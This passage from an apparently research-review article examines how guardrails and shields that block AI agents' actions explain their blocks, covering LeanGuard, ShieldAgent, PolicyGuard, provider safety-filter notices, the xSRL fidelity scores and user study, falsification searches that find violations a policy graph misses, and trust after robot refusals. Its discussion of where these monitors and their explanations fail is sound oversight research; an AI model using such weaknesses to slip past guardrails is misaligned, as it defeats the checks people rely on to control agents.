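In LeanGuard, it did. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, translated the policies of a simulated shop, airline and telephone company into 45 rules covering 43 tools. They used Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs. The guardrail allows a call only if all of the following hold:

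- at least one rule permits it;
- it meets every requirement that applies;
- no rule forbids it;
- every check runs without an error.

When LeanGuard blocks a call, it returns the rules that failed and a hint in plain language, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange. The failed rules come directly from the check, and Sankar and colleagues proved that the check follows the formal meaning of the rules. Nothing verifies the hint, so it could be wrong even when the block is correct.

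They also tested whether the reasons were useful to agents, but did not test this with people. They compared giving an agent the failed rules and the hint with telling it only that the call had not been executed. With reasons, the agents recovered from 48 blocked actions instead of 34, and four of the five language models completed more tasks. The largest model completed fewer, 71.2% instead of 75.9%.

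LeanGuard can also look for a small change that would make a blocked call acceptable. If an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, LeanGuard would block a payment of 70 but allow one of 40. Sankar and colleagues replayed 252 blocks caused by values of this kind, and the program found an acceptable alternative for 88 of them, typically within 2 milliseconds. The method resembles the search for a smallest change suggested earlier for learned shields, except that LeanGuard proves that the new call passes. Someone must still define which changes preserve the user's intention, and the search isn't yet part of the running guardrail.

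*NOMOS* (2026) lists each enforced rule with its identifier, its predicate, the tools it guards and the policy sentence from which the program compiled it. This lets a person check the rule against the policy, which matters when the two differ. For example, two of LeanGuard's rules are stricter than the written policies, and these two alone stopped 164 calls. Citing the written policy to explain those blocks would have been misleading.

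A reason can also be accurate but give people little useful information. *POLAR* (2026) describes a guardrail that blocks actions it cannot reverse and logs a short code for each block. The code NO_CANDIDATE means that the program searched for a complete way to undo the action and found none. The code gives the real reason for the block but does not show that the action was harmful. The log contains 1,745 blocks but does not record which ones prevented harm, and some blocked actions, such as returning a delivered item, can be legitimate requests.

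### When the cited rule is only part of the reason

Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, describe a guardrail in which rules contribute to a decision without settling it. A language model extracts rules from policy documents and translates them into temporal logic. For each proposed action, the guardrail works out which predicates are true and which rules the action would break. Each rule has a learned weight, and a situation gets a higher probability the more weight its satisfied rules have. The guardrail then compares two probabilities:

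difference = P(with the action) − P(without the action)

It blocks the action if the difference is below a chosen limit. Suppose the limit is −0.2, two rules each have a weight of 0.3, and leaving the action out breaks neither rule.

| Rules the action breaks | P(with the action) | P(without the action) | Difference | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | 0.426 | 0.574 | about −0.15 | allow |
| both | 0.354 | 0.646 | about −0.29 | block |

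The action is blocked only because it breaks both rules. ShieldAgent returns the broken rules and a written explanation along with its verdict. In this example, a person would also need the weights and the limit to understand why breaking just one rule would have been acceptable.

Chen and colleagues tested how well guardrails identify the rules an agent has broken. Their benchmark covers six web environments and has 1,080 rules, and people reviewed the correct answers. ShieldAgent's verdicts were right about 91% of the time, and it found 90.1% of the broken rules on average. When they simply gave the policy to the language model GPT-4o and asked for a verdict, it was right 73% to 76% of the time but found only 31.5% of the broken rules. A guardrail can therefore reach the right verdict without identifying which rules were broken. The share of broken rules found also doesn't fall when a guardrail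 cites rules that the agent did not break.

ShieldAgent also retrieves similar past cases, but only as examples for planning its checks. It doesn't present them as evidence that an action is dangerous.

In other guardrails, a language model makes the decision itself. *VEPA* (2026) gives the model a set of formal rules and has it label each one as applicable, inapplicable, overridden by a narrower rule or uncertain. The model then allows or refuses the action and writes a rationale. The rules inform the decision, but the model may set any of them aside. In a simpler version without rules, the model gives its decision before its rationale, so the rationale cannot have influenced the decision unless the model reasoned about the case beforehand.

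*PolicyGuard* (2026) has a language model go through a checklist, give a verdict and write a message of one to three sentences. The model's instructions describe the checklist as "a guide, not a gate", so an unmet item doesn't automatically block the action, as it would in a stricter variant. Both variants could cite the same item, such as a missing confirmation, but only in the strict one is that item enough on its own to block the action. Even then, the language model decides whether the item has been met, and it can make mistakes in both that decision and the message.

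### Blocks with almost no reason

Some companies also run safety filters in front of their language models, and these give much less information. In *DEPUTYBENCH*, Zhao and Lin (2026) tested 12 models as agents in simulated companies, where they had to decide whether a request was permitted. The study recorded the notices shown when a provider's filter ended a run. Anthropic's interface returned the stop reason "refusal" and the category "cyber", with no content from the model. OpenAI's notice was "This content was flagged for possible cybersecurity risk", and Google's was "This request was blocked by Gemini's filters".

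None of these notices cites a rule or identifies the part of the request that triggered the filter, so someone who wanted to correct the request would have to guess what to change. The filter ended 10 of the 13,500 runs in this test. The agent should have refused the request in all ten, and eight were in the same test case. Those eight blocks came before the agent had used any tools, so the filter acted without the company records that the agent would normally have looked up. The outcomes were right, but the notices don't show whether the filter blocked the requests for the reason they were forbidden.

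### How much one rule can explain

Even when a policy has many rules, a person may need only one to understand why an action was blocked. In LeanGuard, one unmet requirement is enough to block a call, so a person who sees that requirement can ignore the other 44 rules. The requirement alone doesn't show whether a corrected call would pass, because that call must also satisfy every other rule that applies. If LeanGuard blocks a call because no rule permits it, there is no single rule to show, and the explanation should say that nothing in the policy authorizes the action. Where rules have weights or can override one another, explaining a block may require several rules.

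The meaning of a rule also depends on its predicates. One of LeanGuard's predicates tests whether an order belongs to the customer, which a program can look up. *PL-Guard* (2026) has rules that are just as short, but one classifies an answer as unsafe if the request seeks "actionable wrongdoing" and the response provides "steps or tactics". People can read this rule easily and still disagree about whether it covers a question about picking locks. To explain the decision, the guardrail would have to show what in the request counted as wrongdoing, rather than just repeat the rule.

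A rule with clear predicates may still not state its purpose. A shop assistant who learns that a customer has not confirmed an exchange knows what to do next and may not need to know why the shop requires confirmation. The purpose matters more when a rule doesn't suit the situation. In the flooded mine, "no pumping when there is methane" and "pump when the water is high" are equally readable, but an engineer who has to relax one of them needs to know that running the pump near methane could cause an explosion.

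## How can one check that an explanation is accurate?

An explanation that is easy to read can still be wrong. When a shield is built from a world model, one can prove that certain explanations match its decisions. This kind of proof isn't possible for explanations drawn from recorded runs, so researchers measure how closely those explanations match the agent's behaviour and report the result as a fidelity score.

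### What can be proved

The Level 1 decision tree of Rieder and colleagues provably agrees with the risk calculation for every state in the world model, because each state ends in exactly one leaf and the leaf's label is the category of all the states in it. Such a tree always exists, because two different states differ in at least one variable and the basic predicates can compare any variable with any constant. The same argument covers a Level 2 tree if all the states in each leaf have the same set of allowed actions.

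A developer can check the tree without relying on the program that learned it, by having a second program run every state through the tree and compare the results with the shield's table. This takes little computation, even with 232,216 entries. An almost exact tree would be a poor substitute, because even a 1% error rate would mean more than 2,000 mistakes, probably concentrated near the boundary between allowed and blocked actions, where people are most likely to ask for an explanation.

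An execution tree has to prove that the risk of a blocked action exceeds ε. This risk is the sum of the probabilities of all traces that end in an accident. Each trace stops at the accident, so none is the beginning of another, and the sum doesn't count any accident twice. There may be infinitely many traces, since an agent can wander over the ice for any length of time before it falls into a hole. But as the program adds more of them, the total converges to the full risk. If the risk is 0.08 and ε is 0.075, the total must pass 0.075 after finitely many traces.

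This argument works only if the risk is strictly above the limit. *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Andrés, D'Argenio and van Rossum, 2008) describes a system that must reach a certain state with a probability below 1 but reaches it with a probability of exactly 1. The probabilities of any finite set of traces add up to less than 1, so only the complete, infinite set proves the violation. The shield of Rieder and colleagues avoids this problem because it allows an action whose risk equals the limit ε, so a violation always means a risk strictly above ε.

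*Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models* (Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues, 2014) points out that finding such sets of traces requires separate algorithms from the risk calculation. A faulty program could therefore give bad evidence for a correct block. Checking the evidence is much easier than finding it, because it only requires multiplying the probabilities of the steps in each trace and adding up the results. The checker also needs the risk table to confirm that the agent takes the safest actions after the blocked one. Otherwise, the traces might only show that a careless agent would crash.

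### Two details that affect the evidence

Two details in Rieder and colleagues' definition of the execution tree could make the evidence inaccurate, and the paper discusses neither. The problems follow from the definition as printed, and the actual software may behave differently. The numbers here are invented.

The search should continue until the total probability of the traces exceeds ε, as the text requires, but the formula lets it stop when the total equals ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a blocked action can fail in two ways, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.02. Under the formula, the search could stop after the first trace. The tree would then show a danger of 0.1, which the shield would have accepted, so it wouldn't justify the block. In the highway and taxiing experiments, ε is 0, so the formula is true before the search has found any traces, and the tree could be empty.

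The other detail is that the agent repeats the blocked action whenever it returns to the current state. Suppose an action fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is, and that a risk-free alternative is available there. The action's risk is 0.1, because the risk formula assumes that the agent switches to the alternative after one attempt. If the agent instead kept repeating the action, its probability of surviving n attempts would be 0.9ⁿ, which approaches zero, so it would be certain to fail eventually.

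With ε at 0.075 this would not show, because the first trace has a probability of 0.1 and the search stops there. But suppose the action can fail in two ways, with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.04, and ε is 0.08:

| Trace | Probability | Part of the action's risk? | In the tree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action fails in the first way | 0.06 | yes | yes |
| The agent stays put, repeats the action, and it fails in the first way | 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.054 | no | yes |
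| The action fails in the second way | 0.04 | yes | no |

The search takes the most probable traces first and stops after two, whose probabilities total 0.114. The tree therefore overstates the danger, since the action's entire risk is 0.1, and it also leaves out the second way of failing. The block is still correct, because 0.06 and 0.04 add up to more than 0.08. A developer could prevent the overstatement by adding a copy of the present state to the model as a starting point. The agent would take the blocked action only in the copy, and the safest action whenever it returned to the original state.

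### Correct evidence can hide the main danger

Even a correct set of traces may give a misleading picture of where the danger comes from. In another example from Andrés and colleagues, a system takes a left branch with probability 0.4 or a right branch with probability 0.6, and both eventually lead to the unwanted result. Each branch has a loop that the system can repeat before moving on. It soon leaves the left loop, so a few short traces account for most of that branch's probability, and the likeliest has probability 0.2. It usually stays in the right loop for a long time, which spreads the 0.6 over a great many traces. The likeliest of these has a probability of only 0.006 and ranks seventh overall.

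If ε were 0.075, the search would stop after the first trace on the left, and the execution tree would not show the right branch. A developer who then repaired the left branch would still have a system that fails with probability at least 0.6.

Andrés and colleagues address this by grouping traces that differ only inside the loops. In the example, this gives two groups with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the more dangerous branch comes first. Grouping by loops as well as by common beginnings might suit the execution trees for Frozen Lake, where an agent can slip back and forth many times before falling into a hole.

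### When the world model is wrong

All of these proofs compare an explanation with the world model, so if the model is wrong, both the shield and its explanation can be wrong.

For example, in the two taxiing models of Rieder and colleagues, the shield must keep the heading error below 20° with certainty. Suppose the aircraft is 10° off course, with plenty of room to the side, and the agent tries to steer another 5° in the same direction. On firm ground, the error would become 15°, from which the aircraft can still steer back, so the shield allows the action. On slippery ground, each steering action has a 0.1 probability of turning the aircraft by 10° instead of 5°, which here would bring the error to 20°, so the shield must block the action.

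Suppose the ground is slippery but the developer has given the shield the model for firm ground. The shield allows the action, so there is no execution tree to look at. The Level 1 tree classifies the state as safe because the heading error is below 12°, which agrees with the shield's table. The explanation describes the shield's calculation accurately, but the calculation is wrong.

Finding the mistake requires information from outside the model. In the firm-ground model, the aircraft never slips, so one recorded slip refutes it. A wrong probability is harder to detect. If the chance of slipping is 10% in the model but 20% in reality, a log of 100 steering actions would contain about 20 slips instead of the predicted 10, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. Checking the probability of a danger that occurs once in thousands of actions would require a far longer log.

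### Fidelity scores for a learned shield

The graphs in *xSRL* summarize recorded runs, so nothing guarantees that they match the agent. The paper therefore reports several fidelity scores. Action agreement is the share of steps at which the agent takes the action that the graph predicts. Policy-selection agreement is the share of decisions for which the graph correctly identifies whether the agent's own policy or the safety policy was responsible. For the estimates of risk and reward, the paper uses a normalized error:

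normalized error = √(average of (value shown − reference value)²) / scale

The error is commonly divided by either the range of the reference values or their mean, and the choice makes a large difference. In the earlier example of ten states near a wall, the estimated risk was 0.1 in seven states and 0.5 in three, and the graph showed the average, 0.22. The square root of the average squared error is 0.183. Dividing by the range, 0.4, gives an error of 46%, while dividing by the mean, 0.22, gives 83%. All of this error comes from averaging, since the individual estimates in the example are assumed to be correct.

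Shefin and colleagues simulated about 2,000 steps for each agent and averaged the scores over five graphs. The base agent learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm. In one condition, an attacker interfered with half of its actions. AdvExRL and RRL-MF add a separate safety policy. AdvExRL trains this policy to differ from an adversary, while RRL-MF uses expert demonstrations. SQRL trains one agent for both the task and safety.

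| Agent | Risk error | Reward error | Action agreement | Policy-selection agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no attack | 44.5% | 30.4% | 63.4% | – |
| SAC, under attack | 43.1% | 39.2% | 42.8% | – |
| SAC with AdvExRL | 33.2% | 32.6% | 34.25% | 59.2% |
| SAC with RRL-MF | 48.4% | 27.4% | 31.7% | 94.7% |
| SQRL | 62.8% | 25.6% | 32.4% | – |

According to the paper's introduction, the graphs are accurate, with a risk error below 33.5% even under attack. Only one of the five agents has an error that low, and the highest error is almost twice that figure. The graphs also correctly predict the actions of the agents with safety mechanisms only about a third of the time. It isn't clear how much of this low score is due to the safety mechanisms, because attacks also lower the score and the table doesn't show whether these agents were under attack.

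The 94.7% policy-selection agreement for RRL-MF is weak evidence that the graph can identify interventions because, as Shefin and colleagues explain, the agent's own policy made most of the decisions. If the safety policy acted in 5 out of 100 steps, a graph that labelled every decision a "task decision" would score 95% without identifying any interventions. For explaining a shield, two other measures would be more informative: the share of interventions the graph identified, and how many of the decisions it labelled as interventions really were.

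Shefin and colleagues recommend separate safety policies because AdvExRL had the lowest risk error. But RRL-MF also has a separate safety policy, and its error was higher than that of the agent with no safety mechanism. The results support recommending AdvExRL more than they support recommending separate policies in general.

The risk error also depends on the reference values. The paper compares the graph's values with "those from the agent's policy". If those reference values are a critic's estimates, a low error shows that the graph matches the critic, but not that the critic predicts collisions. Testing the critic would require grouping actions by estimated risk and counting how often collisions followed.

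### Turning text into rules

Textual explanations are harder to score because a sentence doesn't directly predict an action. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) solves this by converting the text into rules. The method explains a policy, not a safety layer, and works in four steps.

1. Record at least 10,000 steps of a trained agent, and translate the numbers that describe each state into levels such as "low" and "high".
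2. For each action, group the states in which the agent took it. Within each group, find the levels that the most frequent states have in common. A fixed template turns these conditions into text.
3. Convert each condition into a rule, with a weight that reflects how often the agent took the action when the condition was met. If several rules apply, choose the action with the highest total weight. If none applies, use the rule with the closest condition.
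4. Compare the rules' choices with the recorded actions, and let the rules control the agent to see how much reward they earn.

Terra and colleagues also count the conditions in an explanation, the conditions that appear under more than one action, and the states that no condition covers. These counts can reveal a poor explanation even when its agreement with the agent is high. If an explanation gives the same condition for moving left and moving right, a person can't use it to predict which way the agent will move.

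Dividing each variable into more levels made the explanations more accurate but longer. Across four environments, going from two levels to five raised the explanations' agreement with the agent from 74.7% to 80.2%. The average number of conditions grew from 14.8 to 20.3, and the number of conditions shared between actions fell from 2.9 to 0.8.

Rules that often matched the agent's actions did not always perform its task well. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, the rules matched the agent's actions 73.2% of the time on average but earned only 17.4% of the highest reward recorded in that environment. Terra and colleagues attribute such failures to a few wrong actions in critical states. In the hill-climbing car task described earlier, rules with 91.6% agreement reached the top in some episodes.

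One set of rules can earn more reward than another and still describe the agent less accurately. In a simulated mobile phone network, where the agent adjusts the tilt of antennas to improve reception, one set of rules agreed with the agent 80.2% of the time and earned a reward of 10.10. A second set earned 10.88, which was closer to the agent's own 11.08, but agreed with the agent only 70.4% of the time.

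The second step of the method would need to change before it could explain a safety layer. Terra and colleagues got the best agreement by using only the most frequent 70% of the states in each group. Including all of them lowered the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrongly predicted actions, from 54.4 to 42.6. Leaving out rare states suits a description of what an agent usually does, but a shield may intervene in exactly those states. The explanation could then omit the conditions that led to a near-accident even though its overall score had improved.

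Terra and colleagues also had the language models DeepSeek-14B, DeepSeek-32B and Mixtral-8x7B convert the data into text. The models left out some information and made mistakes in presenting the rest, so the final method uses a template instead. These models are small by current standards, and a newer one might do better. Its text would still need checking, and the rule conversion works only if the program can recover precise conditions from the sentences.

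### Searching for failures that the graph misses

Fidelity scores measure how well an explanation matches an agent's behaviour on average, so they may miss rare failures. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage search for these failures. The first stage builds a policy graph with CAPS, the method that xSRL extends, and marks a node as unsafe if a risk critic's estimate is above a threshold. In the second stage, the verification program Storm checks a requirement such as "the agent reaches the goal without entering an unsafe node with probability at least p". If the requirement fails, Storm returns a path through the labelled nodes, for example from the start to the edge of a risk area and then into it.

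If Storm finds no violation, the agent may still be unsafe, because the recorded runs may not include the relevant situations. A second program therefore searches in the simulator. It starts the agent in states with a high estimated risk and uses an ensemble of neural networks to judge how familiar each state is. When a state closely resembles the recorded data, the program alters it slightly to push the agent into less familiar situations. (In the experiments, Le and colleagues ran this search even when Storm had found violations.)

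The method was tested in two navigation environments, Maze and Navigation2, and on a simulated insulin treatment. With a budget of 100 episodes, the search found 94 violations in Maze and 86 in Navigation2, while Storm found 5 to 11 in each environment.

Storm found fewer violations when the graph was less faithful to the agent, which made the agent look safer. The CAPS graph preserved the agent's action in more than 83% of the nodes in Navigation2, 51% in Maze and 37% in the insulin treatment. When Le and colleagues used a simpler clustering method instead, these figures fell to 60%, 36% and 25%, and Storm found only two violations in Navigation2 and none in the other two environments.

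The 83% figure isn't directly comparable with xSRL's 63.4% for the same type of agent in a navigation task, because Le and colleagues count nodes, whereas xSRL counts steps. A node that the agent visits very often therefore carries much more weight in xSRL's score.

Le and colleagues then added a shield that works like the one in xSRL. Storm no longer found any violations in either navigation environment, but the search still found 63 in Maze and 57 in Navigation2. A developer who relied on the graph alone would have concluded that the shield had solved the problem, although it had removed only about a third of the violations the search had found.

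According to the published algorithm, the program records a violation when the risk critic's estimate exceeds a threshold, so these violations are not necessarily collisions. If the critic overestimates the risk, some of the 94 violations may be harmless, and if it underestimates the risk, the search will miss real dangers. Some of the altered states may also be impossible for the agent to reach.

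The paper includes a proof that the probability of missing an existing violation is at most δ, a chosen limit. The proof makes three assumptions:

- Every unsafe run either appears in the graph or starts in a node that the method has marked as high-risk.
- The critic's error is never larger than a fixed amount, for any state and action.
- The neural networks recognize unfamiliar situations, with a probability of failure of at most δ.

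The experiments do not show that any of these assumptions hold, and the first two are much of what a developer would want to check. The proof also assumes that the search will explore every unfamiliar region it needs to, but the experiments limited the search to 100 episodes.

A violation in the graph is not conclusive either, although Le and colleagues treat it as certain evidence that the policy is unsafe. Suppose the node "close to the wall" merges two groups of states. The agent reaches the first group from the start and always gets away safely. It crashes only from the second group, which it never reaches from the start. The graph then shows a path from the start to a crash, even though the agent cannot take that path. A developer can test such a path by running the agent in the simulator from the real starting state and checking whether it ever crashes.

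## Do explanations help people understand and judge an agent with a safety layer?

An explanation can match a safety layer's decision exactly and still not help the person reading it. Checking whether it helps requires tests with people, and few exist for agents with a safety layer. The most direct evidence comes from the *xSRL* study, in which 270 people answered questions about simulated agents with and without a safety mechanism.

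### How the xSRL study worked

The participants were second-year university students and users of Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each received $1.50, plus 10 cents per correct answer. They read a plain-language introduction to the navigation task, the safety constraints and the critics' values, and then watched three videos. In the first, the agent reaches its goal undisturbed. In the second, an attacker interferes with the agent's actions and the agent fails. In the third, the attacker interferes again, but a safety mechanism gets the agent to the goal.

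Each person saw one of three explanations:

- **Local:** the estimated risk and reward at single moments, taken from the states with the highest estimated risk.
- **Global:** a CAPS policy graph, which shows the agent's overall behaviour but no risk values.
- **Combined:** the xSRL graph, which adds both critics' values and the labels for task and safety decisions.

Shefin and colleagues tested each explanation with three safety mechanisms, AdvExRL, RRL-MF and SQRL. That makes nine conditions with 30 people in each.

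Participants predicted what the agent would probably do in a high-risk state, identified why it chose that action (to reach the goal, to avoid a risky area or in response to an attack), and predicted whether it would reach the goal safely. These three questions had right and wrong answers, and participants answered them for both the unprotected agent under attack and the protected agent. In a fourth question, they judged which of the two agents was safer.

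| Explanation | Correct answers, agents without a safety mechanism | Correct answers, agents with one |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 48.14% | 68.88% |
| Global | 60.37% | 73.7% |
| Combined | 60.37% | 77.4% |

Each percentage is based on 270 answers, three from each of 90 people. For the protected agents, the combined group gave 209 correct answers and the global group gave 199, a difference of about one correct answer for every nine people. If the two explanations worked equally well, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in three. For the unprotected agents, each group gave 163 correct answers.

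The graph's advantage over local values is more convincing. The local group gave only 130 correct answers about the unprotected agents, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in 200. These calculations treat all the answers as independent, but each person gave three, so the real evidence is somewhat weaker. The paper reports no significance tests for the study.

Shefin and colleagues predicted that the combined explanation would beat the other two for both kinds of agent, and they say the results confirmed this. But the tie on unprotected agents contradicts half of the prediction. In their introduction, they more carefully describe the two graph-based explanations as comparable in accuracy.

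### A misprint, and where the advantage comes from

The paper also breaks down the results for the protected agents by safety mechanism:

| Explanation | AdvExRL | RRL-MF | SQRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 74.44% | 68.8% | 63.3% |
| Global | 80% | 40.2% | 73.3% |
| Combined | 81.1% | 78.9% | 72.2% |

Each row should average to the figure in the previous table. The local and combined rows do, but the global row averages 64.5% instead of 73.7%. The 40.2% in that row is almost certainly a misprint. Each cell covers 90 answers, and no whole number of correct answers out of 90 gives 40.2% (36 gives 40.0% and 37 gives 41.1%). With 61 correct answers, the cell would be 67.8% and the row would average 73.7%.

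If the 40.2% figure were correct, adding risk values to the graph would have nearly doubled people's accuracy for RRL-MF. With the corrected figure of 67.8%, the combined group gave one more correct answer than the global group for AdvExRL, ten more for RRL-MF and one fewer for SQRL, so its overall advantage comes from RRL-MF. The graph's labels were right more often for RRL-MF than for AdvExRL. Accurate labels may have helped people, but a difference of ten answers is too small to establish that.

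Shefin and colleagues also expected people to understand agents with a separate safety policy better than SQRL, which learns the task and safety together. Across the three explanations, and with the misprint corrected, people answered 78.5% of the questions correctly for AdvExRL, 71.9% for RRL-MF and 69.6% for SQRL. The AdvExRL result fits the expectation, but RRL-MF also has a separate safety policy, and people scored only 2.3 percentage points higher on it than on SQRL. People who saw only the global graph scored lower on RRL-MF than on SQRL.

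### Choosing the safer agent

For the fourth question, participants compared two agents under the same attack. Only one agent had a safety mechanism, and the table shows the share of participants who picked it.

| Explanation | AdvExRL | RRL-MF | SQRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 40% | 93.33% | 76.67% |
| Global | 83.33% | 90% | 80% |
| Combined | 70% | 90% | 83.33% |

Adding risk values to the graph did not help here. Of the 90 people with the global graph, 76 chose correctly, compared with 73 with the combined explanation and 63 with local values.

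The 40% is the oddest result in the study. Only 12 of those 30 people picked the safer agent, fewer than the 15 expected by chance (though random guessing would give 12 or fewer about 18% of the time). Yet the same people answered 74.44% of the other questions about the protected agent correctly, the best result for any group with local values. Apparently they could predict and interpret the agent's behaviour fairly well but couldn't tell that it was the safer one. Seeing the protected agent only at its riskiest moments may have misled them, but this can't be the full reason, because the other two local groups also saw the riskiest moments and chose well.

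Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The share of ratings at 4 or above ranged from 42.86% to 72.4%, and was below half in three conditions, all of which included a graph. In the global condition for RRL-MF, for example, 90% of participants chose correctly, but only 44.83% of the ratings were 4 or above.

### What a group without explanations would have shown

All 270 people received some kind of explanation, so the study can compare explanations with each other but can't show that any of them is better than none. This is a serious gap because someone who has watched videos of one agent failing and the other reaching its goal hardly needs a graph to tell which is safer. Shefin and colleagues suggest that seeing the final outcomes directly influenced people's choices. If a group with only the videos had answered 70% of the questions about protected agents correctly, the local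 values would have added nothing, and most of the accuracy in the other groups would not have come from the explanations.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* describes a randomized trial that makes the missing comparison between people who received explanations (37) and people who did not (33). The trial does not concern a safety layer.

The paper also averages the questions about actions, reasons and success into a single score, though only the question about reasons comes close to testing whether people understand why a safety layer intervened. A group could have raised its average by guessing better whether the agent would arrive. Even the question about reasons concerns the agent's behaviour in a risky state. Participants did not have to say which action the shield had rejected or what would have happened if the shield had allowed it.

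Choosing between the study's two agents was also easier than most real judgements about safety layers, because one agent had a working safety mechanism and the other had none. A developer or buyer usually has to tell a good shield from a mediocre one, or notice that a shield blocks too much.

### Is it enough to show people past runs?

Explaining by past case relies on people being able to see from a recorded run why it ended as it did. *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior* (Gros, Groß and colleagues, 2025) compared people who had plain recordings with people who had annotated ones. The recordings show a simulated car driving through streets with other traffic, where ice, sand and broken road can randomly disturb its movement. The car has a learned policy but no safety layer, and the tool is meant for experts who inspect such a policy before anyone uses it.

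The tool highlights "critical" situations, in which a crash will follow within a few steps unless a vehicle changes its velocity. (Rieder and colleagues use "critical" differently.) Rings on a map show where these situations occurred and how close the crash was, and users can filter them. For a single run, the tool also displays the car's velocity, the action it chose, and the difference between its intended and actual positions. The comparison group saw the runs and their outcomes, with a mark wherever a random disturbance had affected the car, but had to work out everything else, including the car's velocity.

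The participants were 68 students, 34 in each group, who received €20 each. After a warm-up with no time limit, they had 20 minutes to classify seven situations. They had to decide whether each one was critical. If there was a crash, they also had to decide whether it was avoidable, unavoidable or due to chance. If a critical situation ended without a crash, they had to decide whether the agent or luck had prevented it.

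The group with the tool did better on all but one question, but none of the differences was statistically significant (the lowest p-value was 0.08). Gros and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the tool helps people classify situations. The test was too small to show whether it does. With 34 people per group and about half of them answering correctly, a difference usually has to reach about 24 percentage points to be significant. The classes are also hard to tell apart. Gros and colleagues themselves label one example "unavoidable accident" in a caption and "accident caused by noise" in the text.

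In the second part, participants had 30 minutes to find an example of each class and explain why it belonged there. Two experts marked the answers. The group with the tool found about 15% more correct examples and correctly explained 90.14% of those it found. Gros and colleagues describe the latter as a 22% improvement over the comparison group. Both results were significant at the 99% level, with a medium effect on finding examples and a large one on explaining them. The study counted how many examples participants found within the time limit, not how long each took to find, although the paper presents the result as finding situations more quickly.

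Some of this advantage arose because the tool gave participants part of the answer. It marks critical situations using the same definition that they had to apply. The tool also differed from the plain recordings in several ways, so the study can't show which of the map, the filter, the velocities or the highlighting helped.

If a program explains a blocked action by retrieving the nearest past case, it has already done the searching, which is where the study's tool clearly helped. The person would still have to work out why the retrieved run ended in a crash, and the second part of the study suggests that plain recordings make this harder. The classes matter for a shield too, because the crash in a past case may be due to a later driving mistake and not to the blocked action. An annotated case could mark the last moment when braking would have worked, so people wouldn't have to infer it from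 the recording.

### Explaining one refusal

No study published in 2026 appears to have used human participants to test explanations of individual actions that a safety layer blocked for a reinforcement learning agent. The closest studies are about other machines and rely on ratings.

In *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026), 24 security engineers, developers and compliance officers reviewed decisions by a system that blocks software agents' actions, and rated the clarity of its reasons 4.3 out of 5. They reviewed correct and ambiguous decisions but no clearly mistaken blocks, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the reasons would help people notice a mistaken block.

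Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, tested a single refusal in a firefighting game. Each of 38 players searched a burning building with a robot teammate, which followed a fixed program. Halfway through, the player called the robot for help and it did not come for 30 seconds. Half of the players received only the message "I'm busy." The others read that the robot first had to help someone leave the building. Players rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10 at several points in the game:

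| Message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy." | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| With a reason | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Players who were given a reason lost almost as much trust at first as those who weren't, but they then regained nearly all of it, and the difference between the groups at the end was statistically significant (p = 0.026). A longer questionnaire that players filled in before and after the game gave a less clear result. Trust fell by 6.35 points in the group without a reason and by 5.79 in the group with one. Webb and colleagues treat this as further evidence for the explanation because only the drop in the group without a reason was significant, but the two drops are nearly the same size.

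The robot's reason was true, since it was helping someone out of the building. But the players couldn't see this, so an invented excuse with the same wording would have produced the same ratings. A rise in trust after an explanation therefore doesn't show that the explanation was accurate or that people understood the machine better.

The same explanation can also affect trust and satisfaction differently. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) compared three ways for a robot to explain how it avoids obstacles. People rated one as more useful and satisfying than another, and the difference remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.046). They also rated the robot as more dependable with that explanation, but this difference was not significant after the correction (p = 0.134).

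### Four different benefits

An explanation may lead a person to understand an agent better, choose the safer of two agents more often, trust an agent more, or make better decisions while it runs. Improving one of these does not guarantee improving the others. For example, the group that predicted the AdvExRL agent's behavior well misjudged its safety.

| Study | Understanding | Choice of the safer agent | Trust | Decisions during operation |
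|---|---|---|---|---|
| *xSRL* | measured | measured | not measured | not measured |
| Gros and colleagues | measured | not measured | not measured | not measured |
| Webb and colleagues | not measured | not measured | measured | not measured |

Shefin and colleagues asked people about the agents' behaviour and safety in their user study, though they describe it as a test of trust. The only rating that resembles trust is people's confidence in their own choice of agent, and someone can be confident that one agent is safer than another without wanting to rely on either.

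The researchers used the graph to search for weaknesses, which tests the graph's usefulness but not people's decisions. Attacking half the time reduced the unprotected agent's safety by about 72%. Because the researchers planned the attack themselves, this does not show that other developers would find the weak spots with the graph. The results compare how well different agents withstood the attack, but do not measure how much less effective it would have been without the graph.

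To measure decisions during operation, a study would need people to accept or override individual interventions, some of them mistaken. Suppose an operator sees 20 blocks, of which 16 are justified and 4 result from an error in the world model. An operator who accepts every block is right 80% of the time without reading any explanation. With explanations, the operator might recognize 3 of the 4 mistakes but wrongly override 3 justified blocks, and would still be right 80% of the time. The study would therefore have to count justified and dangerous overrides separately. It would also have to record how long each decision took and include a group that is told only that the shield has blocked the action.

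## Which kind of explanation helps people most, and can it mislead them?

The *xSRL* study compared risk estimates with graphs, so it doesn't show whether rules or past cases would help an operator more. Researchers have compared those two for systems that give advice, but the results only partly apply to shields. A person who receives advice still makes the decision, whereas a shield acts before anyone asks why.

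### Rules against examples

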